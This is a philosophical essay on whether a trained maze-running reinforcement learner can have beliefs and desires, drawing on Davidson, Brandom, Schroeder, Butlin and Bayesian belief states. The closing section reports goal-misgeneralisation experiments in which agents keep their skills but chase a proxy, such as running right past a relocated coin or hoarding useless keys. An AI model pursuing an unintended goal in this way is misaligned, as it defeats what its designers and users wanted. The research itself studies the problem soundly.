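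Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore object that no two people could then believe the same thing, since no two share all their background beliefs. Davidson answers, much as Rosenthal does, that similarity is enough, and he adds that some connections matter much more than others. For example, someone's belief that rain comes from condensing water contributes a good deal to her idea of rain, while her belief that it is raining today contributes almost nothing.

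Davidson accepts that there is a continuum of cases and sees little point in deciding exactly where thought begins. But he still requires a great deal of any thinker, including negation, the ideas of "some" and "all", and concepts of objects, places and times. His reason for requiring "some" and "all" comes from the theory of meaning. A language with a finite stock of names and predicates, plus words such as "and" and "not", has infinitely many sentences but only finitely many basic ones. A theorist could list the conditions under which each basic sentence is true without matching any name to an object. Davidson infers that speakers of this language need not have the concept of an object, and that a creature without that concept lacks even the rudiments of thought. The second inference is doubtful, because a creature might believe that there is food here, and be wrong, without dividing the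 world into countable things.

In *Animals, Thoughts and Concepts*, Hans-Johann Glock (2000) takes an intermediate position. He argues that Davidson's points about fine distinctions and holism show which thoughts require language, but do not rule out simple thoughts in animals. Couto (2022) describes the intermediate position as the view that animals can have thoughts that differ in kind, not just in degree, from those of human adults. The teaching page *Donald Davidson* mentions Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that a dog can expect its master to beat it, but not to beat it tomorrow. The remark illustrates a limit on thought without language, because nothing the dog does now, such as cowering, would show that it had tomorrow in mind.

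Other philosophers have set similar limits on what animals can think. Jonathan Bennett argued that animals cannot have beliefs about the past or about all things of a kind, because they cannot show one of these kinds of belief in their behaviour separately from the other. According to John Searle, animals also cannot have thoughts about money, marriages or the days of the week.

Glock's position is more plausible than a complete denial because it explains why people readily say that the dog believes the cat is in the tree but would hesitate to say that it believes today is Thursday. It gives only a little support for attributing beliefs to the maze agent. A dog that thinks a cat is in a tree can wait, circle the trunk, try another approach or lose interest, and these responses give an onlooker some grounds for attributing related beliefs. The agent can only turn left or right, so its behavior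 provides less evidence of related beliefs.

### The concept of a mistake

Davidson relied most on a third argument, which Roskies reconstructs as follows.

1. A creature with any propositional attitudes has beliefs.
2. A creature with beliefs has the concept of belief.
3. A creature with the concept of belief has a language.
4. Therefore a creature with any propositional attitudes has a language.

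The first premise is plausible, because hopes, fears and intentions all seem to depend on beliefs. Davidson supports the second by arguing that nobody can hold something true without understanding that it might be false. Someone who believes there is a dragon in the closet opens the door, finds none and is surprised. On his account, being surprised means recognising that what one thought differs from what is the case, and this requires the concept of belief.

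Davidson applies the point to machines, using the example of a robot that an engineer designs to survive in hostile terrain, with sensors, defensive strategies and the capacity to learn. The robot can make mistakes, but Davidson thinks they are mistakes only from the point of view of the engineer, who built it for a purpose. Similarly, an octopus that has learned to treat the letters V and W differently may pick the wrong one, but its choice will fit some rule, and the rule it breaks is the trainer's. Even a creature that constructs a map of its world may not understand that the map is a map, and so could be wrong. The rats and missiles that Sellars credited with maps would therefore not have beliefs.

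The third premise depends on what Davidson calls triangulation. Two people see a lion, and each hides behind a tree in sight of the other. Each can connect the lion with the other's reaction. Later, in poor light, one of them reacts to a lion as he normally reacts to a gazelle, and the mismatch with the other's reaction makes it possible to think that he has made an error. The second person also helps to settle what the reactions are about. One person's response could be attributed to the lion, the light reaching his eye or the firing of his nerves, but the lion is the nearest cause that both people share. Davidson says that triangulation is necessary but not sufficient for having the idea of error. People fully master that idea when they learn to explain errors, for instance by saying "I thought it was an oasis."

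Neither step from triangulation to language is secure. Roskies points out that two creatures could respond to a lion and to each other without speaking. Robert Lurz objects that Davidson's first two arguments show at most that nobody is justified in attributing beliefs to non-speakers. A chimpanzee might still attribute beliefs to another chimpanzee, even without justification, and that would be enough for it to compare its own view with the other's.

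Engineers could easily reproduce the observable part of Davidson's scenario by training two agents in one maze, where each sees some of the cues and can watch which way the other tends to go. Each agent would respond to both the shared world and its partner. By Davidson's own account, this would still not give either agent the idea of error.

### Surprise in infants and in learning programs

Whether the second and third premises are true depends on what "the concept of belief" means. Roskies tests three readings of the phrase against experiments with children and animals.

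On the strongest reading, a creature has the concept of belief only if it understands that others can have false beliefs. Children begin to show this understanding in the standard tests at about four, but two- and three-year-olds already say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", and it would be strange to deny that they believe anything. The second premise is then false. Some researchers, including Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon, have reported signs of this understanding in fifteen-month-old infants, who have very little language. If these researchers are right, the third premise is false instead.

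On the weakest reading, a creature need only understand that the world may differ from how it takes the world to be. Roskies cites experiments by Karen Wynn (1992) with infants as young as five months. Each infant saw one toy go behind a screen, and then a second. When the screen came down, the infant looked longer if there was one toy than if there were two. Monkeys also look longer at such unexpected outcomes. Since Davidson took surprise to show that a creature has the concept of belief, Roskies concludes that the concept does not require language.

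An intermediate reading of Davidson's argument requires the ability to attribute mental states to others. Brian Hare and colleagues found in 2000 that low-ranking chimpanzees go for food when a dominant rival cannot see it. Roskies admits that the evidence that animals attribute beliefs to others, rather than sight or goals, is less secure. She thinks Davidson's argument seems convincing because readers shift from a weak reading in the second premise to a strong one in the third.

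Peter Carruthers argues that someone can be surprised without thinking about her belief as a belief. If she expects to find a coin in her pocket and finds none, on his account she needs only a mechanism that detects the conflict between "there is a coin" and "there is no coin", widens her eyes and directs her attention to the pocket. If he is right, Davidson loses his main support for the second premise, and the infants' long looks no longer show that they have any concept of belief.

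Reinforcement learning provides an even simpler case of conflict between expectation and outcome. Suppose the maze agent values turning left at 0.9, turns left and finds nothing. The error is 0 − 0.9 = −0.9. If the learning procedure corrects a tenth of each error, it lowers the value to 0.81. The procedure gives the evidence priority over the expectation, which is what Roskies requires of the infant who compares an image of two toys with the sight of one. A few lines of code can do this, which seems too little to count as a concept of objective truth.

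It is more reasonable to reject the second premise, that having beliefs requires the concept of belief, than to attribute that concept to every learning program. Pompe-Alama (2015), in *Crediting Animals with the Ability to Think*, observes that a person may need the concept of belief to recognise that she has beliefs, but asks why she should need it to believe something. A believer must be able to revise its beliefs when the evidence changes, but it can do this without thinking about them as beliefs.

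### Whether Davidson denied belief or doubted it

Couto proposes a milder reading, on which Davidson never meant to deny that animals think and his arguments show only that nobody could confirm it. Young vervet monkeys, for example, sometimes give the wrong alarm call, and adults seem to correct them. An observer cannot tell whether a young monkey comes to recognise its error or merely adjusts its behaviour. On Couto's reading, ascribing a belief to the monkey is "pragmatically justified" if it accounts for what the monkey does, as ascribing one to a heat-seeking missile might be, but this is no evidence that the monkey literally believes anything.

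In the maze example, this would mean that the onlooker's statement is useful for prediction, but that we don't know whether it is literally true. The statement would not be a courtesy, because calling it one assumes that the agent has no belief.

Davidson's late essays fit this reading badly. In "What Thought Requires" (2001), he writes that there is good reason to suppose no other animal on earth inhabits the domain of thought, and he adds, in effect, that certainly no machine does. But he also says he does not doubt that someone could in principle build a thinking machine, and that people could recognise it without clearly knowing what was inside it. His objection was to what existing machines could do rather than to their material.

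Speech is also not always the best evidence of what someone thinks. Pompe-Alama imagines a neighbour who says he is saving for a summer holiday and walks into a casino the next day. People who know his habits will trust his actions over his words. Speech lets an interpreter distinguish many more beliefs than behaviour alone does, but an interpreter who had only speech would often be wrong.

### Belief as commitment

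Robert Brandom connects belief with language in another way. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), he describes assertion as a move in a social practice in which speakers keep track of what each of them has said and what follows from it. A woman who asserts that the reward is in the left arm of a maze commits herself to that claim and to its consequences, such as that the right arm is empty. She may not go on to say that the reward is on the right, and she owes a reason if someone challenges her. If she has a good reason, she is entitled to her commitment, and others may rely on her word and repeat it. For Brandom, a belief is a commitment of this kind, and it gets its content from what it implies, what it rules out and what supports it.

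Brandom thinks nobody could understand believing apart from asserting, so only those who take part in the practice of asserting have beliefs in the full sense, though they need not say aloud everything they believe. People can treat a dog as though it had commitments, but the content of those commitments then depends on the people who interpret the dog.

Like Sellars's rules, Brandom's commitments allow other people to criticise a speaker who contradicts herself. When the maze agent's state changes for no good reason, the agent has made no commitment that anyone could hold it to. But Brandom may be describing what it takes to be *answerable* for a belief, rather than what it takes to have one. When a two-year-old looks for a ball under the bed, it is natural to explain her search by a belief that the ball is there, even though nobody could yet ask her to justify it.

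### Recombining thoughts away from their objects

In *Putting Thoughts to Work*, Elisabeth Camp (2009) proposes that a creature thinks with concepts if it can recombine its representational abilities into many new thoughts, and can do so when the things it is thinking about are not in front of it. A creature that cannot speak could meet this standard. An animal that can represent food behind the rock and a leopard by the stream should then also be able to represent a leopard behind the rock, while looking at neither. One way an animal can show this ability without words is by finding means to an end, such as fetching a tool from one place to reach food it remembers in another.

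Each part of Camp's proposal answers one of Davidson's worries. Recombination connects a thought to others, and independence from present stimuli distinguishes thinking about leopards from merely reacting to them. Camp does not require a thinker to have a concept of error or belong to a linguistic community.

Camp's standard is still demanding. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she has argued that few animals have thoughts structured like sentences. A dog may be able to think that it is chasing a cat but not that a cat is chasing it. Her proposal is also about concepts, and belief requires more. A recombined representation becomes a belief only when the creature relies on it, since a person can imagine a leopard behind a rock without believing one is there.

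The T-maze agent keeps its record of the cues through a stretch of corridor that has none, so it has a little independence from present stimuli, but it has nothing to recombine. Experimenters could change that by putting either food or water in either arm and using separate cues for the type of reward and its location. They would train the agent on food on the left, food on the right and water on the left, and then signal water on the right for the first time. Success would be modest evidence of recombination, while failure would suggest that the agent had stored three whole situations instead of storing the reward and its location separately.

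### Reasoning after the loss of language

People with severe aphasia have lost most of their language through brain damage. If thinking consisted of silently producing sentences, they would have lost most of their ability to reason too.

Varley and Siegal (2000), in *Evidence for Cognition without Grammar*, studied a man known as S.A., who could not reliably produce or understand sentences. He could still reason about the causes of events, and he passed tests that required him to recognise that another person had a false belief, a demanding ability that children show at about age four.

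In *Agrammatic but Numerate*, Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005) tested arithmetic in three men with large injuries to the left side of the brain, which contains the main language areas in most people. The men had severe difficulty with sentences in which word order determines who did what to whom. Order also matters in arithmetic, since 12 − 5 and 5 − 12 have different answers, and brackets can nest one operation inside another. All three men could still do basic calculations and solve problems with brackets. Fedorenko and Varley (2016) review further evidence in *Language and Thought Are Not the Same Thing*. People with almost no remaining language can solve logic problems and find their way around. In healthy adults, the brain areas that respond strongly to sentences do not respond strongly to arithmetic.

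These findings are strong evidence against the view that thought is inner speech. Pompe-Alama suspects that philosophers find this view tempting because an inner voice is what they notice most when they observe themselves thinking. The findings are weaker evidence against Davidson, because all these people learned to speak and lived among speakers for decades. He could say that they acquired the concept of error through conversation and kept it when they lost their grammar. Brandom could add that other people still hold them answerable for what they think, and that they can respond with gestures, drawings or single words.

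The aphasia studies show that people can still have beliefs after losing a working command of sentences, but not that anyone could acquire beliefs without ever having had language. Infants and animals are more relevant to that question, because an agent that has never had language resembles them, not S.A., in this respect.

### Fluent sentences without agreed beliefs

Large language models, which learn to continue text, are the opposite case. A model can generate text that states that the reward is on the left, infers that the right arm is empty, gives reasons, and withdraws the statement when someone points out an error. People still disagree about whether the model believes any of this.

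Davidson discussed an earlier version of the problem in his 1990 essay "Turing's Test". Alan Turing had proposed that a computer thinks if an interrogator cannot tell its typed answers from a person's. Davidson objected that good answers show a command of syntax, the rules for forming sentences, but not that the words mean anything to the machine. To find that out, an interpreter must observe what in the shared world causes the machine's responses. He thought the test failed because it showed the interrogator too little of the world around the machine, not because it hid the machine's inner workings.

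A bare language model predicts which words are likely to follow others. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Murray Shanahan (2024) argues that this is not yet believing, because the model by itself cannot check its words against the world they describe. The objection is weaker when the model is part of a system that receives images, moves a robot and revises its statements after looking. Others, such as Keeling and Street, find it plausible that language models have degrees of confidence even without such a system.

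On Brandom's account, a model's sentences must follow from one another, and the model must also be bound by them. If it says "left" to one user and "right" to another who words the question differently, it is unclear whether it has committed itself to anything. People are inconsistent too, but others can confront the same person with both statements and expect her to settle on one.

Belief could require language even if language models speak fluently without having beliefs, because a necessary condition need not be sufficient. Fluent speech alone does not settle whether they have beliefs, even for philosophers who regard speech as the best evidence of thought. Davidson doubts that a machine that only types can think, because nobody can see how its words connect with things. Anyone can see how the maze agent's behavior connects with things by changing the cues and watching which way it turns,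 but the agent lacks nearly everything else Davidson requires for thought.

### The engineer's belief state

Lambrechts and colleagues use "belief" in a technical sense, to mean a probability distribution over the situations an agent might be in. This distribution, which engineers also call the agent's belief state, involves no sentences. *Planning and Acting in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) divides such an agent into two parts. One part updates the belief state after each action and observation, and the other chooses an action based only on the belief state.

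Suppose that the reward in the T-maze is equally likely to be on either side and that each cue now points to the correct side 80% of the time, independently of the others. The agent has seen two cues, both for "left". If the reward is on the left, the probability of seeing two such cues is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If it is on the right, both cues are wrong, and the probability is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Bayes' rule weights each of these by the prior probability of one half:

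P(left | two left cues) = (0.5 × 0.64) / (0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.04) = 0.64 / 0.68 ≈ 0.94

The agent can reach the same result by updating after each cue. After the first cue, the probability of "left" is 0.8. This becomes the prior for the second cue, which raises it to 0.94. A third cue for "right" would bring it back to 0.8.

The calculation assumes the cues are independent. If the second flash came from the same faulty lamp as the first and just repeated it, the correct probability would still be 0.8, and an agent that answered 0.94 would be overconfident.

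In the general case the situation can also change between observations. The update then has two steps, which engineers write as

b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

Here b(s) is the old probability of situation s. The sum gives the predicted probability of each new situation s′ after action a, and the factor in front weights it by how likely the new observation o is in that situation. The sign ∝ means that the results must still be scaled to add up to 1. If the reward had a 10% chance of switching sides while the agent walked down the corridor, the prediction step would lower the probability of "left" from 0.94 to 0.94 × 0.9 + 0.06 × 0.1, or about 0.85.

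An agent can also use its belief state to decide when to look for more evidence. In a problem that Kaelbling and her co-authors use, a tiger waits behind one of two doors. Opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100, and opening the other gives 10. Listening gives a reward of −1 and indicates the tiger's side correctly 85% of the time. After one sound, opening the door that seems safe gives an average reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, so the agent does better to listen again. If a second sound agrees with the first, the probability that the door is safe rises to 0.97, and the average reward for opening it rises to about 6.7.

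### Whether a belief state is a belief

The probability of 0.94 follows from the cues and the rules of the maze, whatever the agent is like. But if a state inside the agent encodes this number, changes with the evidence as Bayes' rule requires and determines which way the agent turns, then that state responds to evidence and guides action, as beliefs do. Experiments are needed to find out whether trained networks contain such states.

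It is less obvious that the state can be false. If the reward turns out to be on the right, the plain statement that it is on the left is false, but a probability of 0.94 for "left" was still the correct response to the cues. "The agent is 94% confident that the reward is on the left" therefore describes the state better than "the agent believes that the reward is on the left". Counting any confidence above, say, 0.9 as belief would not fit how people usually treat plain beliefs. People who hold ten of them usually take themselves to be committed to all ten together, whereas the agent could believe of each of ten separate mazes that the reward is on the left when the probability that it is right about all ten is only about 0.55.

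An agent can reach some of the same conclusions by updating a belief state as by logical inference. In a story attributed to the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus, a hunting dog comes to a place where three roads meet, sniffs two of them, finds no scent and runs down the third without sniffing. The dog seems to have reasoned that its prey took one of the three roads and, since it didn't take either of the first two, must have taken the third. Michael Rescorla (2009) argues in *Chrysippus' Dog as a Case Study in Non-Linguistic Cognition* that probabilities over a mental map explain the behaviour equally well. This explanation doesn't require the dog to have words for "or" and "not". Suppose each road is equally likely and, when a scent is present, the dog misses it one time in ten. After the dog finds no scent on two roads, the relative weights of the three are 0.1, 0.1 and 1, so the third has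 a probability of 1/1.2, or about 0.83.

Rescorla's explanation weakens the case for logic in animals, but it helps the case for belief without language. A system of probabilities that must add up to 1 treats some possibilities as excluding others, so evidence against one counts in favour of the rest. This meets some of Brandom's requirements for inference, but none of the social ones.

Recombination is harder to find. The T-maze has only two hidden situations, so the agent's belief state is a single number, with no parts to rearrange into a new thought. An agent that kept separate probabilities for where the reward was, what it was and which doors were open could combine them to represent situations it had never met, which would bring it much closer to Camp's standard.

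The agent also lacks a concept of error, though a richer belief state could contain a partial substitute. Suppose the agent does not know whether its cues are 80% reliable or useless, and starts with even odds. A cue points to the wrong side with probability 0.2 if the cues are reliable and 0.5 if they are useless. Finding that one cue was wrong lowers the probability that they are reliable from 0.5 to 0.29, and a second wrong cue lowers it to 0.14. The agent would then trust its cues less, as a person trusts a witness less after being misled. But it would represent only the cues as unreliable, not its own belief as mistaken. It also could not discover that its list of possibilities was wrong. If the designer gave zero probability to the reward being in the corridor, Bayes' rule would keep it at zero whatever the agent observed.

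Finally, people use one belief for many purposes, as the rabbit mentioned earlier uses one map to reach both shelter and food. The maze agent uses its number only to choose a turn that earns a reward. Experimenters could replace the reward with something harmful, let the agent learn this outside the maze, and then show it the same cues. If the agent turned away from the side the cues indicated the first time it was tested, it would have used its estimate of the thing's location for a new purpose. If it kept turning towards that side, its state would look more like an instruction to turn than a belief about the maze.

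## Reward, value and desire

The onlooker at the T-maze also says that the agent wants the reward. A belief that food is on the left explains a left turn only if the agent wants food, so anyone who takes her talk of belief seriously has to ask what the agent's desire could consist of.

Beliefs and desires differ in what philosophers call direction of fit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) compares a belief to a declarative sentence, which is true if it matches the world, and a desire to an imperative, which someone fulfils by making the world match it. A woman who finds no tea in the cupboard should stop believing there is tea there, but she can go on wanting some. Her desire may lead her to go out and buy tea, enjoy the thought of it and keep thinking about it. Philosophers disagree about which of these effects, if any, is essential to desire.

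A trained agent's desire might be the reward signal, the value function, a goal it represents, or a disposition of the whole policy to bring something about. What the agent desires can differ depending on which of these counts as its desire.

### The reward signal

Reward seems the obvious candidate because designers use it to set the agent's task. Haas reports in *Reinforcement learning* that, according to the field's standard textbook, all goals and purposes can be understood as maximising expected total reward. Abel and colleagues note that this "reward hypothesis" is true only of preferences that satisfy five axioms. One axiom requires a ranking of every pair of options, even pairs that people may find impossible to compare, such as a walk on the beach and breakfast. Even where the hypothesis holds, it concerns how someone can describe a goal, and the trained agent need not have the goal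 its designer described.

In the simplest set-up, the reward is a number that arrives after the action, too late to explain the turn that led to it. A reward of 1 does not, by itself, represent food or the left arm of the maze. Once training is over, the designers can switch the reward off without changing which way the agent turns.

The essay *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* illustrates the role of reward with an agent called DEDRA, who starts with no desires, and a demon that edits her desires. If DEDRA gives an outcome 10 points of desire and the reward turns out to be −5, the demon lowers her desire for whatever it guesses was responsible. DEDRA's desires are the learned values, and the demon uses reward only to adjust them. She might come to want reward itself if she had a concept of it, but she might just as well want food or friendship and never think about reward.

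The philosopher Timothy Schroeder connects reward with desire more closely. On his theory, an organism desires something if it uses representations of that thing to drive reward-based learning. He argues that a single dopamine-releasing brain system causes the actions, pleasures and patterns of attention that people associate with desire. Since this system's output is a learning signal, he concludes that to want something is to treat it as a reward, much as water turned out to be H₂O.

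*The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober, 2024) retells an example from Schroeder's later work with Nomy Arpaly. Juan, an inexperienced dancer, steps back at the right moment and his partner smiles. If his brain responds to the smile with a positive learning signal, he desires the smile or something it signifies, such as her approval. The desire is the lasting arrangement that allows such a smile to produce the signal, not the momentary signal itself, so Juan can have the desire while he is asleep.

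According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theory implies that a creature unable to move or feel could still want sunny days. Many readers will find that hard to accept, but it means that an agent can have desires without speech or feeling. The T-maze agent does not meet the theory's conditions for desire because no representation of food inside it drives its learning. Instead, a program outside the agent checks which arm it has entered and issues the reward. Animals have no such program, so, as Haas explains, they have to work out how rewarding something is from a taste or a feeling of warmth.

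Engineers could meet Schroeder's condition by giving the agent a part that recognises food and generates the reward internally. But if they then fixed the network's weights, the agent would stop learning and so, on Schroeder's account, would apparently stop desiring food, although it would run the maze exactly as before. A theory of what moves an agent to act should not make desire depend on whether the agent is still learning.

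The theory is open to doubt even for humans. A review of *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that Schroeder blurs two senses of "reward". In the ordinary sense, a reward is something deserved or worked for, while in the psychologist's sense it is whatever reinforces behaviour. Discovering how reinforcement works therefore need not reveal what it is to be given something one wants. The review also objects to his account of hunger, according to which a child who reaches for a roll wants it only as a way to keep certain bodily levels steady.

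### Expected value

Pober keeps Schroeder's reward system but identifies desire with expected reward rather than received reward. He imagines Homer, who buys a chocolate bar that he loved as a child. Homer's mouth waters before he eats the bar, but he finds it far too sweet. On Schroeder's theory, Homer did not want the bar, because eating it produced no reward. Arpaly and Schroeder can reply that he wanted a certain taste and wrongly believed that the bar would provide it. Pober thinks it more natural to say that Homer wanted the bar and was disappointed by it.

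His main argument is about timing. Desires lead people to try to get things, so they must be active before people get those things. In a 1992 experiment by Wolfram Schultz and colleagues, monkeys learned to press a lever for apple juice when a light blinked. At first their dopamine cells responded when the juice arrived. Later the cells responded to the light instead of the juice, which the monkeys by then expected. Expected reward therefore occurs early enough to motivate the press. Similarly, the maze agent has its value of 0.9 for turning left before it turns, early enough to motivate the turn.

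Haas includes both reward and expected value in her account of desire because people want many things only as means. Grinding coffee beans is not rewarding in itself, but it has a high expected value because it leads to coffee. Similarly, the steps along the corridor in Lambrechts and colleagues' maze had value only as a way to the treasure. On Haas's account, an agent could want to walk down the corridor even if nothing in it was rewarding.

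Arpaly and Schroeder reject expected reward as a candidate for desire because a prediction is true or false, and a desire is neither. Pober sees no reason why desires cannot represent, since they involve representations too. This reply shows that a desire can have content, but it does not address what should happen when the content and the world disagree. When the agent finds no reward, the learning procedure lowers the estimate, which is how a belief should change. Yet the same estimate makes the agent turn left, which is what a desire does. Philosophers sometimes call states with both directions of fit "besires", and they disagree about whether any exist.

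Beliefs and desires are hardest to separate in a model-free agent, because its action values combine the probability of a reward with its size. An observer could interpret the same value as near certainty of a small reward, or as a strong desire for a large reward that the agent thinks unlikely. The value alone gives no reason to prefer either interpretation.

Learning doesn't separate belief from desire either. After an unrewarded left turn, the agent lowers the value of turning left by the same amount whether the food has moved or is still there but has become worthless. A person would revise a belief in the first case and lose a desire in the second. A network that produces action values may compute them from separate states for the food's location and its worth, but it doesn't need separate states to choose well in training.

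### When food loses its worth

Psychologists who study animal learning use the outcome-devaluation test to separate these two kinds of change. In a typical version, a rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenters then remove the lever and make the food unattractive, for example by pairing it with illness. Finally, they bring the lever back and watch whether the rat presses it, but they give no food, so the rat cannot learn at this stage that pressing leads to something it no longer wants. A rat that presses less has connected the lever with the food and the food with its new value, while one that presses as before is acting from habit.

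In a T-maze version, the left arm always holds food with a reward of 1, and the right arm always holds water with a reward of 0.5. A model-free agent learns a value of 1 for turning left and 0.5 for turning right. A model-based agent learns that left leads to food and right to water, and separately that food is worth 1 and water 0.5. Both agents turn left. The experimenters then give each agent the food in another room, with its reward now set to 0, and return the agents to the start of the maze.

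| Agent | Value of left | Value of right | Next turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either agent, before the change | 1 | 0.5 | Left |
| Model-based, after the change | 0 | 0.5 | Right |
| Model-free, after the change | 1 | 0.5 | Left |

The model-based agent changes its turn at once, because it calculates the value of turning left from the food's new value. What happened in the other room does not change the model-free agent's stored value for a left turn. If that agent keeps learning in the maze and corrects a tenth of each error, the stored value falls to 0.9 after one left turn, to 0.81 after two, and below 0.5 only after seven.

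A model-free agent might pass the test if it had trained on similar changes. With a hunger signal and enough practice, it could learn to turn left when hungry and right when full. A fair test therefore needs a change that the agent has not practised. The result also matters more than whether the learning method is called model-free, since a network trained without a built-in model may still learn to plan.

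Failing the test once would not show that a creature has no desires. A person may absent-mindedly drive towards the office on a Saturday and still want many things. Haas notes that animals have goal-directed behaviour, habits, and unlearned responses that are even harder to change than habits. Chickens, for instance, will peck hundreds of times at a feeder that gives them no seeds. But the simple maze agent has only its habit, and no other behaviour that might reveal a desire.

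The model-based agent has a better candidate for a desire, because it represents how much food is worth separately from where the food is. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) describes R-Max, a learning program that keeps two tables. One records which situation each action is likely to lead to, and the other records the reward to expect in each situation. The program adds up the expected rewards for action sequences of a fixed length, then takes the first action of the sequence with the highest total. The first table resembles beliefs about the maze, and the second resembles desires.

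The second table is more like a set of desires because it ranks outcomes, while the first records how to reach them. The agent needs both to make a choice. A critic could say that the second table also contains only beliefs, in this case about reward, since experience corrects its entries just as it corrects those in the first. But experience changes human tastes too, and Homer will probably not want another bar.

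*Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* describes a design that separates the two more clearly. The agent learns to predict, for example, how much food a plan will provide. A simpler mechanism then adds points for food when the body is hungry and subtracts them when it is too full, so the same prediction can raise a plan's score at one time and lower it at another. Such an agent would have something close to a represented goal. The ordinary T-maze agent does not, because its training never required it to distinguish where food is from how much it is worth.

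### Agents and reasons

Calling the maze learner an "agent" suggests that it has goals. Butlin thinks the word is accurate for systems trained by reinforcement learning, but not for those trained by supervised learning, in which each training example comes with its correct answer. He looks for the minimum that agency requires, starting from the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory.

Dretske counts an output as an action only if the system learned to produce it in response to an inner state, and learned this partly because the state was correlated with something in the environment. For example, a bird that pecks at red pellets and finds them tasty learns to peck whenever its visual system enters the state that goes with red pellets. Dretske holds that this state then represents red pellets, and he is willing to say that the bird believes they are in front of it. Thermostats also have inner states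 that correlate with temperature, but their makers, rather than their own learning, linked those states to the heating.

Butlin accepts that learning is required but argues that Dretske's conditions are too weak. AlexNet, an image classifier, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. Some pattern of activity in its network correlates with pictures of pandas, and training connected that pattern to the output "panda" because of that correlation. AlexNet therefore satisfies Dretske's conditions, but it isn't natural to say that it pursues any goal.

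According to Butlin, the missing element is sensitivity to what an output makes possible later. AlexNet receives the right label for each picture, and its answer has no effect on which picture comes next. A reinforcement learner's actions affect what it observes next, so to do well it must learn to reach situations from which it can get reward, even if the steps on the way earn nothing. Butlin proposes that a system is an agent if it has learned to produce outputs selectively, through a process that responds to this instrumental value.

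Model-free learning can meet this condition because it passes credit back from a reward to the steps that led to it. Model-based learning meets it by predicting what actions will lead to. But a program that plans with a model its programmer supplied is not an agent on Butlin's account, because it has learned nothing. A program that repeatedly picks one of several slot machines to find out which pays best is generally not an agent either, because its choices do not change the situation it faces.

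The slot machines are a problem for the running example. If the maze moves the agent along automatically and leaves it to choose only the final turn, that choice leads to no later situation the agent can exploit, so the learner does not qualify. It does qualify if it has to walk down the corridor itself, as in the maze that Lambrechts and colleagues used, because each step forward then has instrumental value.

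Butlin's account also makes agency depend on history. A network trained by supervised learning to copy every move of a reinforcement learner, much as the T-maze networks learned from an expert, would not be an agent. A reinforcement learner remains an agent even after its designers freeze its weights, because its outputs still result from the right kind of learning. Schroeder's theory seems to imply that the same frozen network would no longer have desires.

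Butlin argues that two networks with identical behaviour can differ in agency, because actions are outputs with a certain kind of explanation. The reinforcement learner goes forward because doing so led to reward in its own past, whereas the copy goes forward because the expert did. The two networks acquired the same behaviour in different ways, though knowing this does not help predict what either will do next.

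Butlin (2023) goes further in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, arguing that systems that use a model to search ahead can do something that one may reasonably call acting for reasons. The devaluation test makes this plausible. The model-based agent turns right because right leads to water and water is now worth more than food, and if either fact changed, the agent would choose differently once it had learned of the change. The agent cannot give this reason when challenged, so it does not meet Brandom's requirements for believers, but a person can also act for a reason without being asked to state it.

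Not everyone would count model-free learners as agents. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) takes the essential property of agency to be the ability to make counterfactual models, which represent what would happen if one acted differently. Model-free learners only compare stored values and do not do this. The disagreement is partly about how to use the word "agent", but both accounts treat systems that represent the outcomes of their actions as special.

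### The agent that ran past the coin

On the simplest version of the most widely held theory of desire, to want something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about. The theory does not require a represented goal, and this version would let an onlooker attribute desires to a whole policy without looking inside the network. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the objection that, on this version, a woman who tends to stutter wants to stutter. On a more careful version, to want something is to be disposed to do whatever one *believes* is likely to bring it about, so an agent without beliefs could not want anything. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he sees, gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it. Many philosophers doubt that he wants the radios to be on, despite his disposition to turn them on.

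A claim about what an agent wants can at least be wrong about the agent's dispositions. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. The levels varied a great deal, but in training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agents became good at reaching the coin, and anyone watching would naturally have said they wanted it.

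The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They had learned to move right, which in training had always led to the coin. Further experiments supported this explanation over the idea that the agents were heading for the wall.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. Their formal definition has two conditions. The agent must earn little reward in the new setting, and its path τ must satisfy

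p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

on average. Here p_agt(τ) is the probability of the path if it came from a system that pursues some reward or other, and p_dev(τ) is its probability if it came from an arbitrary policy that pursues nothing. An agent that wandered about or fell into every pit would fail the second condition, so its poor score would show a lack of ability and not a different goal.

Counting how often an agent gets the coin can mislead an onlooker into believing that the agent wants it, because an agent that runs through a level often hits the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with an agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. In the new levels, a baseline agent got the coin 55.50% of the time, and the trained agent did only 3.63% better. The paper suggests that even this small advantage may have come from avoiding monsters and lava and not getting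 stuck.

In other experiments by Langosco and colleagues, the natural description of what the agent wanted failed in different ways. A simulated mouse that had always found cheese in the upper right corner of its maze went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Another agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line. When it had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem 89% of the time, not counting trials in which it had to cross the line to get there. Before the test, saying that the agent wanted the yellow line could have meant that it wanted the colour or the shape.

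Another agent earned reward only by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was worthwhile. When the researchers instead provided twice as many keys as chests, the agent still tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests, even though the extra keys were useless and fetching them delayed its reward. Like the coffee beans, the keys had been valuable only as a means. But a person who had enough ground coffee would stop grinding, while this agent tended to keep collecting keys after it had enough.

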